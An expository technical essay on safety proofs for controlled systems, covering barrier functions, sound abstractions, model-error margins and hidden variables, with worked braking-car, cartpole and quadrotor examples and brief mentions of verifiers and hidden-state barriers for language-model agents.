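# Safety guarantees proved over an engineered state space, and where they stop

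## What is proved, and about what

A safety proof is a mathematical argument that a system will never enter a condition its designers have ruled out. Engineers write such proofs for trains, cars and robots, and lately for software agents built on language models. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to two sources. In the 1940s Nagumo worked out when a moving system stays inside a given set. In 1977 the computer scientist Leslie Lamport introduced safety as a property of programs, meaning roughly that bad things do not happen. Both lead engineers to define a set of acceptable conditions and prove that the system cannot leave it.

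The region is defined over a set of variables. The *physical state* of a system is its actual condition together with that of its surroundings. For a car, that includes everything from the temperature of the brake discs to the gravel on the next bend, and nobody can write it all down. A proof therefore uses an *engineered state*, a much shorter list of variables that a designer chose or a computer learned from data. For a car approaching an obstacle, distance and speed may be enough. The *encoder* maps each physical state, or the sensor readings of it, to an engineered state.

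The *safe region* is the set of engineered states that the specification permits, and the *failure set* is everything outside it. For the car, the safe region is every state with a distance of zero or more. The region is based on an *intended concept*, the outcome that people want to avoid or secure, which in this case is a collision.

### Why invariance is enough

A car one metre from a wall and moving toward it at 20 m/s is still in the safe region, but no brake can stop it in time. Showing that the current state is safe is therefore not enough. The proof needs an *invariant set*, which is a set that the system never leaves once inside. If the system starts in an invariant set that lies wholly within the safe region, it stays in the safe region, and so out of the failure set, for all later time.

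Authors define "safe set" differently. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) calls the permitted region the constraint set and uses "safe set" for a part of it in which the system can remain. It calls a set control invariant if, from each state in the set, some available control would keep the system inside, and forward invariant if the controller in use does keep it inside.

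To check invariance head-on, one would have to follow every trajectory from every starting point forever. Nagumo's theorem replaces this with a check at single points. Describe the set by a smooth function h that is nonnegative inside it and negative outside. The system can leave only if h falls through zero. If the rate of change of h is at least zero wherever h equals zero (and h has a nonzero slope there), then h cannot cross, and the set is invariant. A function that does this work is a *barrier function*. The modern version, which Ames and others developed, puts a condition on the whole set instead of its edge alone:

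rate of change of h ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. In the simplest case α(h) = kh for a positive constant k, and the inequality integrates to h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−kt). The value of h may shrink towards zero, but it never gets past it.

A *certificate* is any mathematical object whose checked properties imply safety, and a barrier function is one widely used kind. Researchers now often train a neural network to serve as the barrier, but the network is only a candidate until somebody has verified the inequality over the whole set.

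### The braking car

A car is travelling at speed v = 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle at distance d = 40 m, and its brakes slow it at a rate of a = 6 m/s². The car needs v²/(2a) = 400/12 = 33.3 m to stop, which leaves a margin of 6.7 m.

Now let h be that margin, h = d − v²/(2a). Under full braking the distance changes at rate −v and the speed at rate −a, so h changes at rate

−v − (v/a)·(−a) = −v + v = 0.

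The margin stays constant for the whole stop. After 25 m the car is travelling at 10 m/s, has 15 m left and needs 8.3 m to stop, so the margin is still 6.7 m. Since h never falls, the set of states with d ≥ v²/(2a) is invariant under full braking. Every state in this set also has d ≥ 0, so the set lies inside the safe region, which completes the proof.

The safe region itself is not invariant. A car 30 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s satisfies d ≥ 0, but it needs 33.3 m to stop, so it will hit the obstacle at about 6.3 m/s under any controller. *Braking within Barriers* (Gacsi, Kiss and Molnar, 2025) makes the general point that a vehicle with limited brakes may be unable to stay within the set a user specifies. Wang and colleagues applied a standard method for constructing barrier functions, which ignores control limits, to a simulated car on a race track. The resulting "safe" set contained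 many states from which the car could not have stayed within its constraints.

The car has to brake harder as its margin shrinks, but fully only when the margin runs out. If u is the commanded acceleration, negative for braking, the barrier inequality becomes u ≤ a(kh/v − 1). With k set to 1 per second, the car must brake at 4 m/s² or harder at 40 m, and may coast at 53.3 m, where the bound is zero. A *safety filter* can apply this rule to an untrusted driver or a learned controller. It lets through any command that satisfies the inequality and replaces any other with the nearest one that does.

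Logicians prove the same thing by machine. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a train that must stop before a point e. Safety is x ≤ e, where x is the train's position, and the invariant is x + v²/(2B) ≤ e, where B is the braking rate. The proof assistant KeyMaera X can confirm that the invariant holds at the start, that it implies safety, and that each pass through the control loop preserves it. The controller in the model may always brake. It may accelerate only if the train would still have room to stop after accelerating for a full control cycle. For the car, with a cycle of half a second and an acceleration of 2 m/s², this test requires 47 m, so at 40 m the car may not accelerate. The model does not specify which permitted action the controller chooses, so one proof covers every controller that accelerates only when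 the test allows it, including a learned one. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) contains a proof of the same form for an automated car, with the minimal braking distance as its invariant.

### Kinds of engineered state

A proof over two variables is easy, and the main reason to keep the number of variables small is computational. One direct way to find the largest invariant set is to lay a grid over the state space and check at each point whether any control can keep the system out of the failure set. With 101 values per variable, two variables need 10,201 points, four need more than 10⁸ and six need more than 10¹², according to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026). Storing a single number at each point of the six-variable grid already takes several terabytes. A 64 by 64 greyscale camera image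 has 4,096 variables, and the number of points in its grid would have more than 8,000 digits.

Methods cleverer than a grid help in particular cases, but the general problem remains hard. Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* that constructing a barrier function is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm handles every case in reasonable time as the system grows. For hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with discrete switches such as a change of gear, verification is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case. *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability* (2026) proves that true reachability properties do have proofs when they are robust, roughly when they survive small perturbations, but this does not guarantee that a proof can be found quickly.

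Designers have responded with quite different engineered states.

**Hand-chosen variables**, such as distance and speed, suit machines whose equations of motion engineers already know. Wang and colleagues use five for a race-track car, two for position and one each for heading, speed and turn rate. A person can read such a state, and the invariant can sometimes be written as a formula.

**A finite grid** over hand-chosen variables can be used when the equations exist but no formula for the invariant set does. The usual method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, gives each state a value for how close the system would come to failure under the best possible control. If the value is nonnegative, some control can keep the system from failing. Wang and colleagues put the practical limit at about six variables. Even their five-variable car, limited to a 6 m by 4 m space and a speed of 1.5 m/s, needed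 a grid of 122 × 82 × 72 × 13 × 17 points, or some 159 million. The method interpolates values between the points, so the result approximates the true set and improves as the grid gets finer.

**A learned latent vector** is used when the robot works from camera images, or when nobody can write the constraint as a formula. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) gives the example of not spilling a container, which is hard to express as an inequality over joint angles. A neural network compresses each observation into a short list of numbers, the latent vector, and often the same training yields a *world model*, a network that predicts how the vector will change. People label examples as safe or unsafe, and another network learns the boundary. This can save a lot of work, but the variables have no names, and the encoder's training objective may have had nothing to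 do with safety.

**The hidden state of a language model** is a special kind of latent vector. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step its inner layers hold a long vector of numbers that depends on the whole text so far. *BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) treats the sequence of these vectors as a trajectory and a trained classifier of harmful responses as the barrier function. It works on the hidden state rather than the text because a small classifier on the hidden state adds little computation, while a second language model that judges the words as they appear adds considerable computation.

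**Symbolic facts about an agent** are statements that are true or false, used in place of numbers. The agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, such as a booking database. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety property for such agents as a formula of temporal logic, which has operators like "always" and "eventually", over propositions about the agent's actions and states. In *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), one airline rule in effect lets the agent cancel a reservation only after a call on the same reservation has confirmed that no flight had been flown. An automated verifier can check every path through a proposed plan against that rule before the agent accesses the database. Company policies are largely about the order of steps, eligibility and records, which logic handles well. The engineered state here is the log of calls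 and the values they returned.

### From the proof to the world

In each of these cases the theorem is about the engineered state, but people care about the physical one. *Transfer* is the step from a property of the engineered state to the same property of the physical state. Lutkus and colleagues write that a guarantee about the latent model alone "is not immediately useful", because the model is an artificial construct and the robot is what moves. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) warn in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* that a certificate on the latent vector does not automatically certify the true system. Guarantees about distance and speed also need transfer, but this is easier to overlook because the variables have familiar names.

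Written out in full, the claim "this car will not hit the obstacle" rests on five premises:

1. The proof is valid. In the model, no trajectory that starts in the invariant set reaches the failure set.
2. The model covers the real motion. Whatever the engineered state actually does, the model allows for it.
3. The engineered state separates safe from unsafe. No dangerous physical state shares its engineered state with a harmless one.
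4. The sensed state is close enough to the true one for the margin to absorb the difference.
5. The region matches the intended concept. To stay inside it is to avoid the outcome that people wanted to avoid.

Someone also has to establish by sensing that d is at least v²/(2a) when the controller takes over the car.

The proof shows only that its conclusion follows from its assumptions. The calculation for the car used two equations, distance changing at rate −v and speed at rate −a, and some algebra. It holds for any pair of quantities that obey those equations, whether on a dry road, in a video game or on paper. On ice, the same car cannot reach 6 m/s², but every line of the proof remains correct. A proof checker would accept the same file on either road, so its acceptance cannot be evidence about which road the car is on. Nor can it be evidence that the radar is calibrated, or that distance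 and speed register every hazard. The remaining premises relate the file to the world and need other support, such as brake tests, sensor trials, an analysis of the encoder or an argument about what the specification ought to contain.

Separation and fit are easily confused. Separation concerns the variables. If a safe and an unsafe situation have the same engineered state, no region drawn over that state can admit one and exclude the other. Fit concerns the region the designer chose. For example, the condition d ≥ 0 permits a car to stop one centimetre from a pedestrian. If that is unacceptable, the variables are still adequate, and the designer should have required a larger distance.

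Researchers who build these systems often state such premises as conditions of their results. Feng and colleagues note that older, fixed shields need an accurate model of every safety-relevant aspect of the system. Tran and colleagues make their guarantee conditional on the learned barrier capturing the intended property. In work by He and colleagues, a language model drafts the formal rules from the written policy. The researchers then check by hand, clause by clause, that each enforceable rule in the policy about changing the database has a formal counterpart. The verifier that later approves a plan relies on that check being correct.

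## When a proof about a model covers the real system

A proof about a model covers the real system if the model leaves nothing out, so that whatever the system can do, the model can do as well. A model with this property is a *sound abstraction*. It may also allow behaviour that the real system never shows. For a system that moves in discrete steps, soundness comes down to three conditions on the encoder E, which takes a physical state x to the engineered state E(x):

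1. If the system may start in x, the model may start in E(x).
2. If the system can step from x to x′, the model can step from E(x) to E(x′).
3. If x is unsafe, E(x) lies in the failure set.

Suppose we have proved that the model never reaches its failure set, and let x₀, x₁, …, xₙ be any run of the real system. By condition 1, the model can start in E(x₀). By condition 2, if the model can reach E(xₖ), it can also reach E(xₖ₊₁). By induction, it can reach E(xₙ). If xₙ were unsafe, condition 3 would put E(xₙ) in the failure set, which would contradict the proof. So no real run ends in an unsafe state.

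The argument needs condition 2 to hold at every step. A model that omits even one step the real system can take gives no guarantee, because the system may take that step first.

Computer scientists developed this idea for programs. *Abstract interpretation* (Cousot and Cousot, 1977) gave a single account of program analyses that had looked unrelated. For instance, an analyser might keep only the interval in which each variable must lie and still prove that a program never divides by zero. *Abstract Interpretation* (Cousot, 2008), a later overview, distinguishes unsound abstractions, which miss errors and so may lead a tool to pass a faulty program, from incomplete ones, which raise false alarms about correct programs. Debugging is unsound because it leaves out some executions. No automatic tool can be sound, complete and certain to finish for every program, so designers who want safety usually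 accept false alarms.

Researchers who study interacting systems call condition 2 *simulation*. Chatterjee, Chaubal and Kamath (2012), in *Faster Algorithms for Alternating Refinement Relations*, start from refinement, which holds when a specification allows every behaviour of an implementation. Simulation is the local form of refinement. It compares single steps, and the induction above extends the result to whole runs.

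### The braking car on a grid

A model of the car that brakes at 6 m/s² can divide distance into cells 10 m wide and speed into five cells: stopped, 0–2, 2–8, 8–14 and 14–20 m/s, where each range includes its upper end. One step of the model is one second of full braking. In that second, a car that starts at v m/s, where v is at least 6, slows by 6 m/s and travels v − 3 metres. A car in the 14–20 cell therefore drops to the 8–14 cell and travels between 11 and 17 m. To satisfy condition 2, the model must allow a step to every cell that some car in the current cell could reach. The failure set is any distance below zero. Distance never grows while the car brakes, so checking once a second misses no collision.

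For each grid, the table gives the model's reachable cell nearest the obstacle when the car starts at 40 m and 20 m/s.

| Seconds | Real car | 10 m cells | 2 m cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 m, 20 m/s | 40–50 m | 40–42 m |
| 1 | 23 m, 14 m/s | 20–30 m | 22–24 m |
| 2 | 12 m, 8 m/s | 0–10 m | 10–12 m |
| 3 | 7 m, 2 m/s | crash | 4–6 m |
| 4 | 6.7 m, stopped | | 2–4 m |

The crash in the third column is a false alarm. Every car in the starting cell has at least 40 m to stop and is traveling at most 20 m/s, so each stops with at least 6.7 m to spare. The model shows a crash because a cell does not record where in it the car is. After one second the real car is at 23 m, but the model has to allow for 20 m, and a second later it has to allow for 0 m instead of 9 m. With 2 m cells, the loss at each step is smaller and the proof succeeds, though it guarantees only 2 m of clearance when the actual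 minimum is 6.7 m.

The separate cell for a stopped car matters too. If a single cell covered all speeds from 0 to 2 m/s, a stationary car in the model could creep forward by up to a third of a metre every second, and it would eventually crash however narrow the distance cells were.

Both grids err on the safe side. To avoid false alarms, a programmer might instead follow only the centre of each cell. The earlier car, at 30 m and 20 m/s, cannot stop in time, but the centre of its 10 m cell is at 35 m and 17 m/s. One second of braking takes that centre to 21 m, in the 20–30 cell. The centre of that cell, at 25 m and 11 m/s, goes to 17 m. The centre of the next, at 15 m and 5 m/s, stops with 12.9 m left. The car never crashes in this model, and a proof checker would accept the argument. But after one second the real car is at 13 m, and the model fails condition 2 on this first move because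 it has no step from the starting cell to the 10–20 cell.

### "Never" transfers, "can" does not

A model can include runs that the real system doesn't have and still prove that something never happens. If none of the model's runs crashes, none of the real runs among them does either. But a proof that something *can* happen may rely on a run that the real system doesn't have. In the sound 10 m grid, one run from the cell at 30–40 m and 14–20 m/s ends with the car stopped 10 to 20 m short of the obstacle. A car that starts at 35 m and 15 m/s does stop there, but a car that starts in the same cell at 30 m and 20 m/s cannot. Cousot makes the same point about model checking, where a model may be right for safety properties but wrong for liveness properties, which claim that something good eventually happens.

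Controller design combines the two kinds of claim, because there must be some input that keeps the system safe whatever the surroundings then do. The usual tool is *alternating simulation*, which treats each step as a move in a game. For every input in the model, the real system must have an input whose every possible result matches a possible result of the model's input.

Reissig, Weber and Rungger (2015), in *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers*, use two tiny systems to show why this definition is too weak in practice. In one system, two physical states share an engineered state. Input 1 moves the system to a new state from the first physical state, and input 0 leaves it where it is. In the second physical state, the effects are swapped. A suitable input exists in both, so the definition holds, but a controller that receives only the engineered state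 cannot tell which input to use.

In their other example, one physical state corresponds to two states of the model, and a memoryless controller for the model uses a different input in each. The model's earlier path determines which of the two states it is in. The physical state doesn't record that path, so the real controller needs memory even though the abstract one didn't. In practice, engineers provide this memory by building the whole abstraction into the controller, and an abstraction can have millions of states and billions of transitions.

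Reissig and colleagues' remedy is the *feedback refinement relation*, which has two requirements. Any input that the model permits in an engineered state must also be available in every corresponding physical state. When the system takes that input, every engineered state that corresponds to a possible result must be among the model's successors. A controller designed on the model can then run on the real system with only a device that reports the current engineered state between them. Reissig and colleagues prove that the relation is both necessary and sufficient for this. On a grid, *Quantitative Implementation Strategies for Safety Controllers* (2017) relates each physical state to the cell that contains it. Cells may also overlap to handle sensor error, so that the relation covers either label that a car near an edge may get.

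### When the model is slightly wrong

A learned model rarely satisfies condition 2 exactly, because it predicts a single next value that is slightly off. The theory of Lutkus and colleagues still applies if these errors have a known limit.

The *induced safe set* is the set of engineered states that remain after encoding every unsafe physical state (the failure set) and removing the results from the engineered space. No unsafe physical state encodes to a state in this set, so condition 3 holds by construction. However, the construction also excludes any safe physical state that lies on the same fiber as an unsafe one, meaning that both encode to the same engineered state.

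Next comes the *model error*, written γ. At a physical state x, the engineered state really changes at some rate, and the model predicts another. With f for the model's prediction,

γ = sup over x of ‖ real rate of change of E(x) − f(E(x)) ‖.

The supremum, sup, is the smallest upper bound on the gap over all physical states in the region where the system operates. Lutkus and colleagues call a model with such a bound γ-forward-conjugate. They also define a backward version, which compares the two motions in the original state space.

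Now let h be a barrier function for the model. The barrier inequality in its simplest form, with its constant now written α, is

rate of change of h ≥ −αh.

Let L be a bound on the gradient of h, meaning that h changes by at most L when the engineered state moves by one unit. The real motion differs from the model's by at most γ, so it can lower the rate of change of h by at most Lγ:

real rate of change of h ≥ −αh − Lγ.

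If g = h + Lγ/α, the inequality becomes dg/dt ≥ −αg. This is the barrier inequality for g, so g stays nonnegative if it starts nonnegative. The real system can therefore cross h = 0, but h never falls below −Lγ/α. If the set where h ≥ −Lγ/α lies inside the induced safe set, the physical system is safe. In practice, a designer leaves this margin by placing the barrier further from the unsafe states.

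Suppose a car is moving slowly towards a trailer in a yard. The engineered state is the distance d between them, and the controller sets the car's speed directly and can reverse. With h = d and α = 0.5 per second, the car may approach at no more than 0.5d metres per second. In the model the trailer is parked, but it is actually rolling towards the car at up to 0.5 m/s, so γ = 0.5 m/s. Since h changes by one metre per metre, L = 1. The margin is Lγ/α = 1 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 1 m, so h could fall to −1 m, which means a collision. The designer should use h = d − 1 instead. At d = 0 the rule then makes the car back away at 0.5 m/s, the trailer's maximum speed.

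This works only because the car can reverse. Between h = 0 and h = −Lγ/α, the barrier inequality requires h to rise in the model, but a car that can only brake cannot increase its stopping margin d − v²/(2a). If the obstacle drifts towards the car at 0.5 m/s, the 3.3-second stop from 20 m/s uses up 1.7 m of the 6.7 m margin, and the obstacle reaches the stationary car ten seconds later. The formula Lγ/α does not apply when the stopping margin is the barrier, however small γ is.

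### Two case studies

Lutkus and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated cartpole, a cart that must balance a pole. A neural encoder compressed its four physical state variables to two. The certificate was a Lyapunov function V, the counterpart of a barrier in proofs of stability. V shrinks along every trajectory, so the system settles. In discrete time, V must fall to at most a fraction ρ of its value at each step. With a model error γ and a V of steepness L, the theory guarantees no further decrease below a residue of Lγ/(1 − ρ). The estimates were L = 25.60, γ = 0.0183 and ρ = 0.85, which give a residue of 3.13. The largest usable starting region was V ≤ 6.71. The theory therefore guarantees a decrease in V only from 6.71 to 3.13, a modest result for a model error below 0.02. The residue is large mostly because V is steep and decays slowly.

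When the researchers computed the effect of the error directly along trajectories instead of bounding it by Lγ, the residue fell to 1.93. In simulation the cartpole did better still, settling from a much larger region into a much smaller one. The bound was conservative in this case, but it was not a proof, because the researchers estimated γ by checking a grid of points inside a region they had also estimated, from simulated runs. They state that they did not rigorously verify the system.

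The other study involved two vehicles on a plane, one actively controlled and one driving straight at constant speed. The physical state had six variables, a position and a heading for each vehicle. The researchers chose the encoder by hand, keeping the relative position and the active vehicle's heading. An unmodelled disturbance of size at most 1 acted on the active vehicle, so γ = 1 follows by algebra. The barrier was the distance between the vehicles minus a constant, which gives L = 1, and with α = 2 the margin is 0.5. To keep the vehicles at least 4.5 units apart, the controller aimed for 5. The researchers then applied the disturbance at full strength, directed straight at the other vehicle. The active vehicle reached its goal and stayed at least 4.5 units away, on a route where its ordinary controller alone would have brought it closer than that.

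The vehicle result is much firmer than the other one because the researchers didn't have to measure γ. They assumed a bound on the disturbance, and the simulator kept the disturbance within it. Anyone who uses the same controller on a real vehicle has to find out how large the disturbance is.

### Relaxing the single margin

Lγ/α is a single number for the whole region, calculated on the assumption that the controller knows the state exactly. Three later papers each relax part of this.

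Bousias, Stamouli and colleagues (2026), in *On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems*, let the margin vary with the mismatch. They design a barrier b₁ on a simple system and carry it over to a complicated one by means of a *simulation function* V, which measures how far apart a state of one system is from a state of the other and which shrinks over time under a suitable link between their inputs. For each complicated state x, they find the closest simple state Π(x) and set

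b₂(x) = b₁(Π(x)) − φ(V(Π(x), x)).

The margin φ must grow fast enough that the decrease in V offsets both the change in b₁ and any remaining error in the dynamics. The margin is large where the two systems differ and zero where they match.

Their demonstration flies a simulated quadrotor among spherical obstacles. The simple system is a point whose acceleration the controller sets at will. The planned trajectory passed through obstacles, and the filtered one avoided them all. But the example barely tests the margin. The closest simple state is the quadrotor's own position and velocity, so V and φ are both zero there, and the dynamics mismatch is exactly zero by the paper's calculation. The example leaves open the requirement about available inputs that Reissig and colleagues included in their relation. The point can accelerate immediately in any direction, but a quadrotor's rotors push only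 along its own axis, so it has to tilt first. A matching description of its motion therefore does not ensure that it can produce in time the acceleration the barrier requires.

*From Points to Sets* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the controller has the exact state. In the paper, a quadrotor carries a load on a rigid rod through a gate 1.2 m square. The system has 16 state variables, which an encoder compresses to eight, and three barriers cover vertical clearance, sideways clearance and the energy of the swing. The controller puts a box of possible states around the current estimate and passes it through the encoder, using a method whose output is guaranteed to contain the encoding of every state in the box. It then takes the lowest value of each barrier over that output.

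The set-based controller got through the gate in all five scenarios. A controller that evaluated the barriers only at the estimate succeeded once, and one with a fixed safety margin succeeded twice. In 135 of 3,324 evaluations, the estimate looked safe but some state in the box was not. The fixed margin did poorly because uncertainty affected the barriers unequally. On average, it lowered the vertical clearance barrier by 0.070 and the swing energy barrier by 0.006, so the fixed margin of 0.031 was too small for the first and five times too large for the second. I would not rely on the exact scores, because five runs are few and the estimate-only controller failed the easiest scenario while passing a harder one.

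A box around the state accounts for uncertainty about where the system is, but error in the learned model needs a separate allowance. Wu and colleagues measured that error at 547 validation steps near the gate and found a maximum of 2.46. The controller allowed 0.36 for model error in vertical clearance, but the theorem requires about 2.7. The allowances for all three barriers were too small, so the transfer theorem certifies none of them, and the improvement at the gate is an experimental finding. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute most of the gap to extreme swings of the load near the edge of the training data.

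Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025), in *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, return to cells and transitions. Their starting point is that a latent vector usually stands for many physical states, which may move on to different places. The next latent value is therefore a set:

g(z) = every E(x′) that the system can reach in one step from some x with E(x) = z.

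They learn this set with a Gaussian process, a regression method that gives an error bound with each prediction, and add an unobserved coordinate for whatever the encoder dropped. They then divide the latent space into cells and allow a transition from one cell to another if the predicted set, widened by the error bound, touches the second cell. This is condition 2 with an error bound for each cell instead of a single γ.

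Their specification is to reach a goal while avoiding unsafe regions, so the latent unsafe region must include everything that an unsafe state could map to, and the latent goal must exclude everything that a state outside the goal could map to. Reed and colleagues criticise Lutkus and colleagues for offering no sound way to define the latent domain, and they restrict their own encoder to a convex network so that they can find these regions by sampling. They prove that if every path from a cell satisfies the specification, then with confidence of at least 1 − δ, so does every physical trajectory that starts in that cell. The δ, which was 10⁻⁵ in the experiments, comes from sampling the regions, which makes the abstraction statistically sound.

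Compression sometimes made the proof easier as well as reducing computing time. In a three-variable system that spirals towards the origin, an abstraction learned from data in the original space failed to show that the system ever reaches it. One variable changed so slowly that a cell appeared to have a transition back to itself, so the model could stay there forever. The two-variable latent version mixed slow and fast motion, which removed those loops, and the method verified practically the whole space. With a six-variable version and an obstacle, it verified 47 per cent of the latent space.

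The largest test had 26 variables, made up of the two coordinates of a robot's position on a plane and 24 range readings. The method compressed them to two and verified 48 per cent of the latent space. Building the abstraction took about 6,200 seconds. In a fixed map the robot's position determines all 24 readings, so the system has only two independent variables and is a much easier test than one with 26 would be.

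### Why a sampled γ is not enough

The theorem requires an upper bound on γ, the supremum of the model error, but the largest error observed in a sample gives only a lower bound. Cousot finds the same flaw in debugging, which also misses some cases.

If the 547 steps near the gate were independent draws from the conditions the quadrotor will meet, we could say with 95 per cent confidence that at most about 0.55 per cent of future steps will have an error above 2.46. The controller runs 50 times a second, so even that rate would allow one such error about every four seconds, and the sample puts no limit on its size. The allowance of 0.36 is weaker still, because it was the 99.5 per cent quantile of the measured errors and so leaves out the largest of them. A controller can also steer the system into states that were rare in the test data, and then the 0.55 per cent bound no longer applies.

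Samples can yield a true upper bound on γ if the error changes by at most K per unit of distance and every physical state lies within r of a tested one. Then γ is at most the largest measured error plus Kr. But the tested points must cover the *physical* state space, because γ is the supremum of the error over that space. Testing ten values per variable takes 10,000 points for the cartpole and 10¹⁶ for the quadrotor with its load. The encoder reduces the work of finding a barrier, but not the number of points needed for this bound.

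Reed and colleagues avoid the grid, but their error bound depends on a constant that measures how sharply the true dynamics can vary. When the equations are unknown, one option they give is to estimate the underlying rate of variation from samples. The theorem assumes the constant is correct, so its 99.99 per cent confidence does not account for the chance that the estimate is too low.

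## Safety-relevant information the state leaves out

Even a proven bound on the model error covers only the variables in the engineered state. The physical system has other variables, and some of them, such as road friction for the car, affect whether it is safe.

The *fiber* over an engineered state is the set of physical states that the encoder maps to it. The fiber over 40 m and 20 m/s contains every car at that distance and speed, whatever its tyres or the road. Friction can therefore differ from one of these cars to the next. According to the American highway officials' association, AASHTO (1994), it depends on the pressure, composition and tread of the tyres, on the pavement, and on any moisture, mud, snow or ice.

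On a dry road the car stops with 6.7 m to spare. The assumed braking rate of 6 m/s² is realistic, since the Queensland Government's *Stopping distances on wet and dry roads* gives an average family car a dry braking distance of 27 m from 70 km/h, which works out at 7 m/s². If the road is wet and the tyres can deliver only 4 m/s², the car needs 400/8 = 50 m to stop but has only 40 m, so it hits the obstacle at √(400 − 2 × 4 × 40) = √80, or about 8.9 m/s. A filter that receives only distance and speed has to treat the two cases alike, because their engineered state is the same.

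Mootz and colleagues, in *Latent Safety Filters*, measure how much safety varies along a fiber. Let h(x) be the true safety margin of the physical state x, nonnegative when x is safe. For the car it is d − v²/(2a), where a is the deceleration that the road really allows. Pick one reference state x_z on the fiber over each engineered state z. The *fiber defect* is

D(z) = sup [h(x_z) − h(x)], over all reachable x with E(x) = z.

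The defect is the furthest that true safety can fall below the reference value among states the encoder cannot tell apart. States safer than the reference do no harm, so they do not count toward the defect. If the reference is the dry road, the defect at 40 m and 20 m/s is 6.7 − (−10) = 16.7 m. At speed v, the defect is v²/8 − v²/12 = v²/24, which gives 4.2 m at 10 m/s and 37.5 m at 30 m/s.

If the wet road were the reference, the defect would be zero and the reference margin would be −10 m. The guaranteed margin is −10 m with either reference, because 6.7 − 16.7 = −10 − 0.

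AASHTO bases its design stopping distances on wet pavement, where friction is lower. The car's designer can do the same by using d − v²/8 as the barrier. At 20 m/s, the car must then keep 50 m clear, which is 16.7 m more than it needs on a dry road. This barrier still assumes a minimum friction. On ice that allows a deceleration of only 1 m/s², the car needs 200 m to stop from the same speed. If friction has no lower limit, the stopping distance has no upper limit and the defect is infinite. The minimum friction therefore has to come from outside the proof. The Federal Highway Administration lists other variables of the same kind, including the driver's reaction time, braking efficiency and the slope of the road.

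### A hidden variable that defeats every certificate

Friction can at least stay constant during a stop. Mootz and colleagues construct a system in which the omitted variable grows. The physical state is a pair (x₁, x₂), and the encoder keeps only x₁, so z = x₁. The motion is

rate of change of x₁ = u,

rate of change of x₂ = bx₁ − ax₂,

where u is the control input and a is negative, so x₂ feeds its own growth. True safety is h = 1 − x₁ − ℓx₂, with ℓ positive.

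The latent model needs only the first equation, which it reproduces exactly, so the model error is zero. The function 1 − z satisfies the barrier inequality at every rate. If the controller applies no input and the system starts at x₁ = 0, the engineered state stays at 0 forever and the barrier stays at 1.

The physical outcome depends on x₂. If x₂ starts at 0, it remains there and h stays at 1. If x₂ starts at 0.1, with a = −1 and ℓ = 0.5, then h = 1 − 0.05eᵗ, which turns negative after three seconds and is below −1,000 after ten, while the barrier still has the value 1.

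Mootz and colleagues define a certificate as a function φ of the engineered state that never overstates true safety, meaning that φ(E(x)) ≤ h(x) for every reachable x. In this system, h has no lower bound over the reachable states where E(x) = 0, so no value of φ(0) can meet this condition. Retraining the barrier or replacing it with a larger network therefore cannot produce a certificate.

This example doesn't contradict the transfer theorem of Lutkus and colleagues, which requires the certified set to lie inside the induced safe set. Every fiber here contains an unsafe state, so the induced safe set is empty and the theorem certifies no states as safe. An engineer would discover the problem by computing that set, but not by measuring only the model error, which is zero here.

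Three properties of x₂ together rule out a certificate: the engineered state contains no information about it, it is unstable, and true safety falls without limit as x₂ grows. Mootz and colleagues show what changes when one of these properties is missing.

Suppose x₂ does affect x₁, through an extra term cx₂ in the first equation. An observer can then compute x₂ as (rate of change of x₁ − u)/c, but a small c amplifies measurement noise. If c is 0.01, an error of 0.01 in the measured rate becomes an error of 1 in x₂.

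If a is positive, x₂ decays towards a level that depends on x₁. As long as x₁ is bounded, so is x₂, and the designer can allow for the worst value.

Safety can still be certified even when x₂ is hidden and unstable, if the harm x₂ can cause is bounded. For example, if ℓ tanh(x₂) replaces ℓx₂ in the safety function, the term levels off at ℓ however large x₂ becomes, so 1 − z − ℓ never overstates safety. With ℓ = 0.5, the system is safe whenever z is at most 0.5, even while x₂ grows exponentially. The worst-case rule for wet roads works similarly because a minimum friction limits how much the omitted variable can add to the stopping distance.

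### Why no monitor after the encoder can help

The safe and unsafe runs of this system have identical engineered states and inputs at every moment. Mootz and colleagues state as a corollary that no causal function of the latents and inputs can distinguish the two runs. A causal function uses only present and past values, and these are the same in both runs however far back the function looks. One such function is the gap between predicted and observed latent motion, which is zero throughout.

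The corollary covers many existing designs. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz and colleagues point out that latent safety values, latent barrier functions and monitors of model error all depend only on the latent and the action. The corollary does not cover a monitor with its own sensor, because that monitor receives information the encoder did not pass on.

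In a physical version of the problem, the encoder for a frictionless cartpole keeps the pole's angle and angular speed but drops the cart's position and speed, which do not affect how the pole moves. The cart is safe while it stays within 2 m of the centre of the track. Mootz and colleagues simulated two runs in which the pole started at 0.1 radians. In one, the cart began at rest in the centre and ran off one end of the track after 9.0 seconds. In the other, it began 1.5 m from the centre, moving outwards at 0.5 m/s, and passed the opposite end after 1.8 seconds. The latents, inputs and prediction errors were identical in the two runs.

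The car is a milder case because friction has a detectable effect once braking reaches the limit it sets. When braking at less than 4 m/s², the car moves the same way on a wet road as on a dry one. At 40 m and 20 m/s, the filter from the braking example requires exactly 4 m/s², so the records of distance, speed and braking command match up to that point. A moment later the filter requires more, and on the wet road the car slows less than the model predicts. A monitor can detect the difference, but by then the car is 10 m short of the distance it needs to stop.

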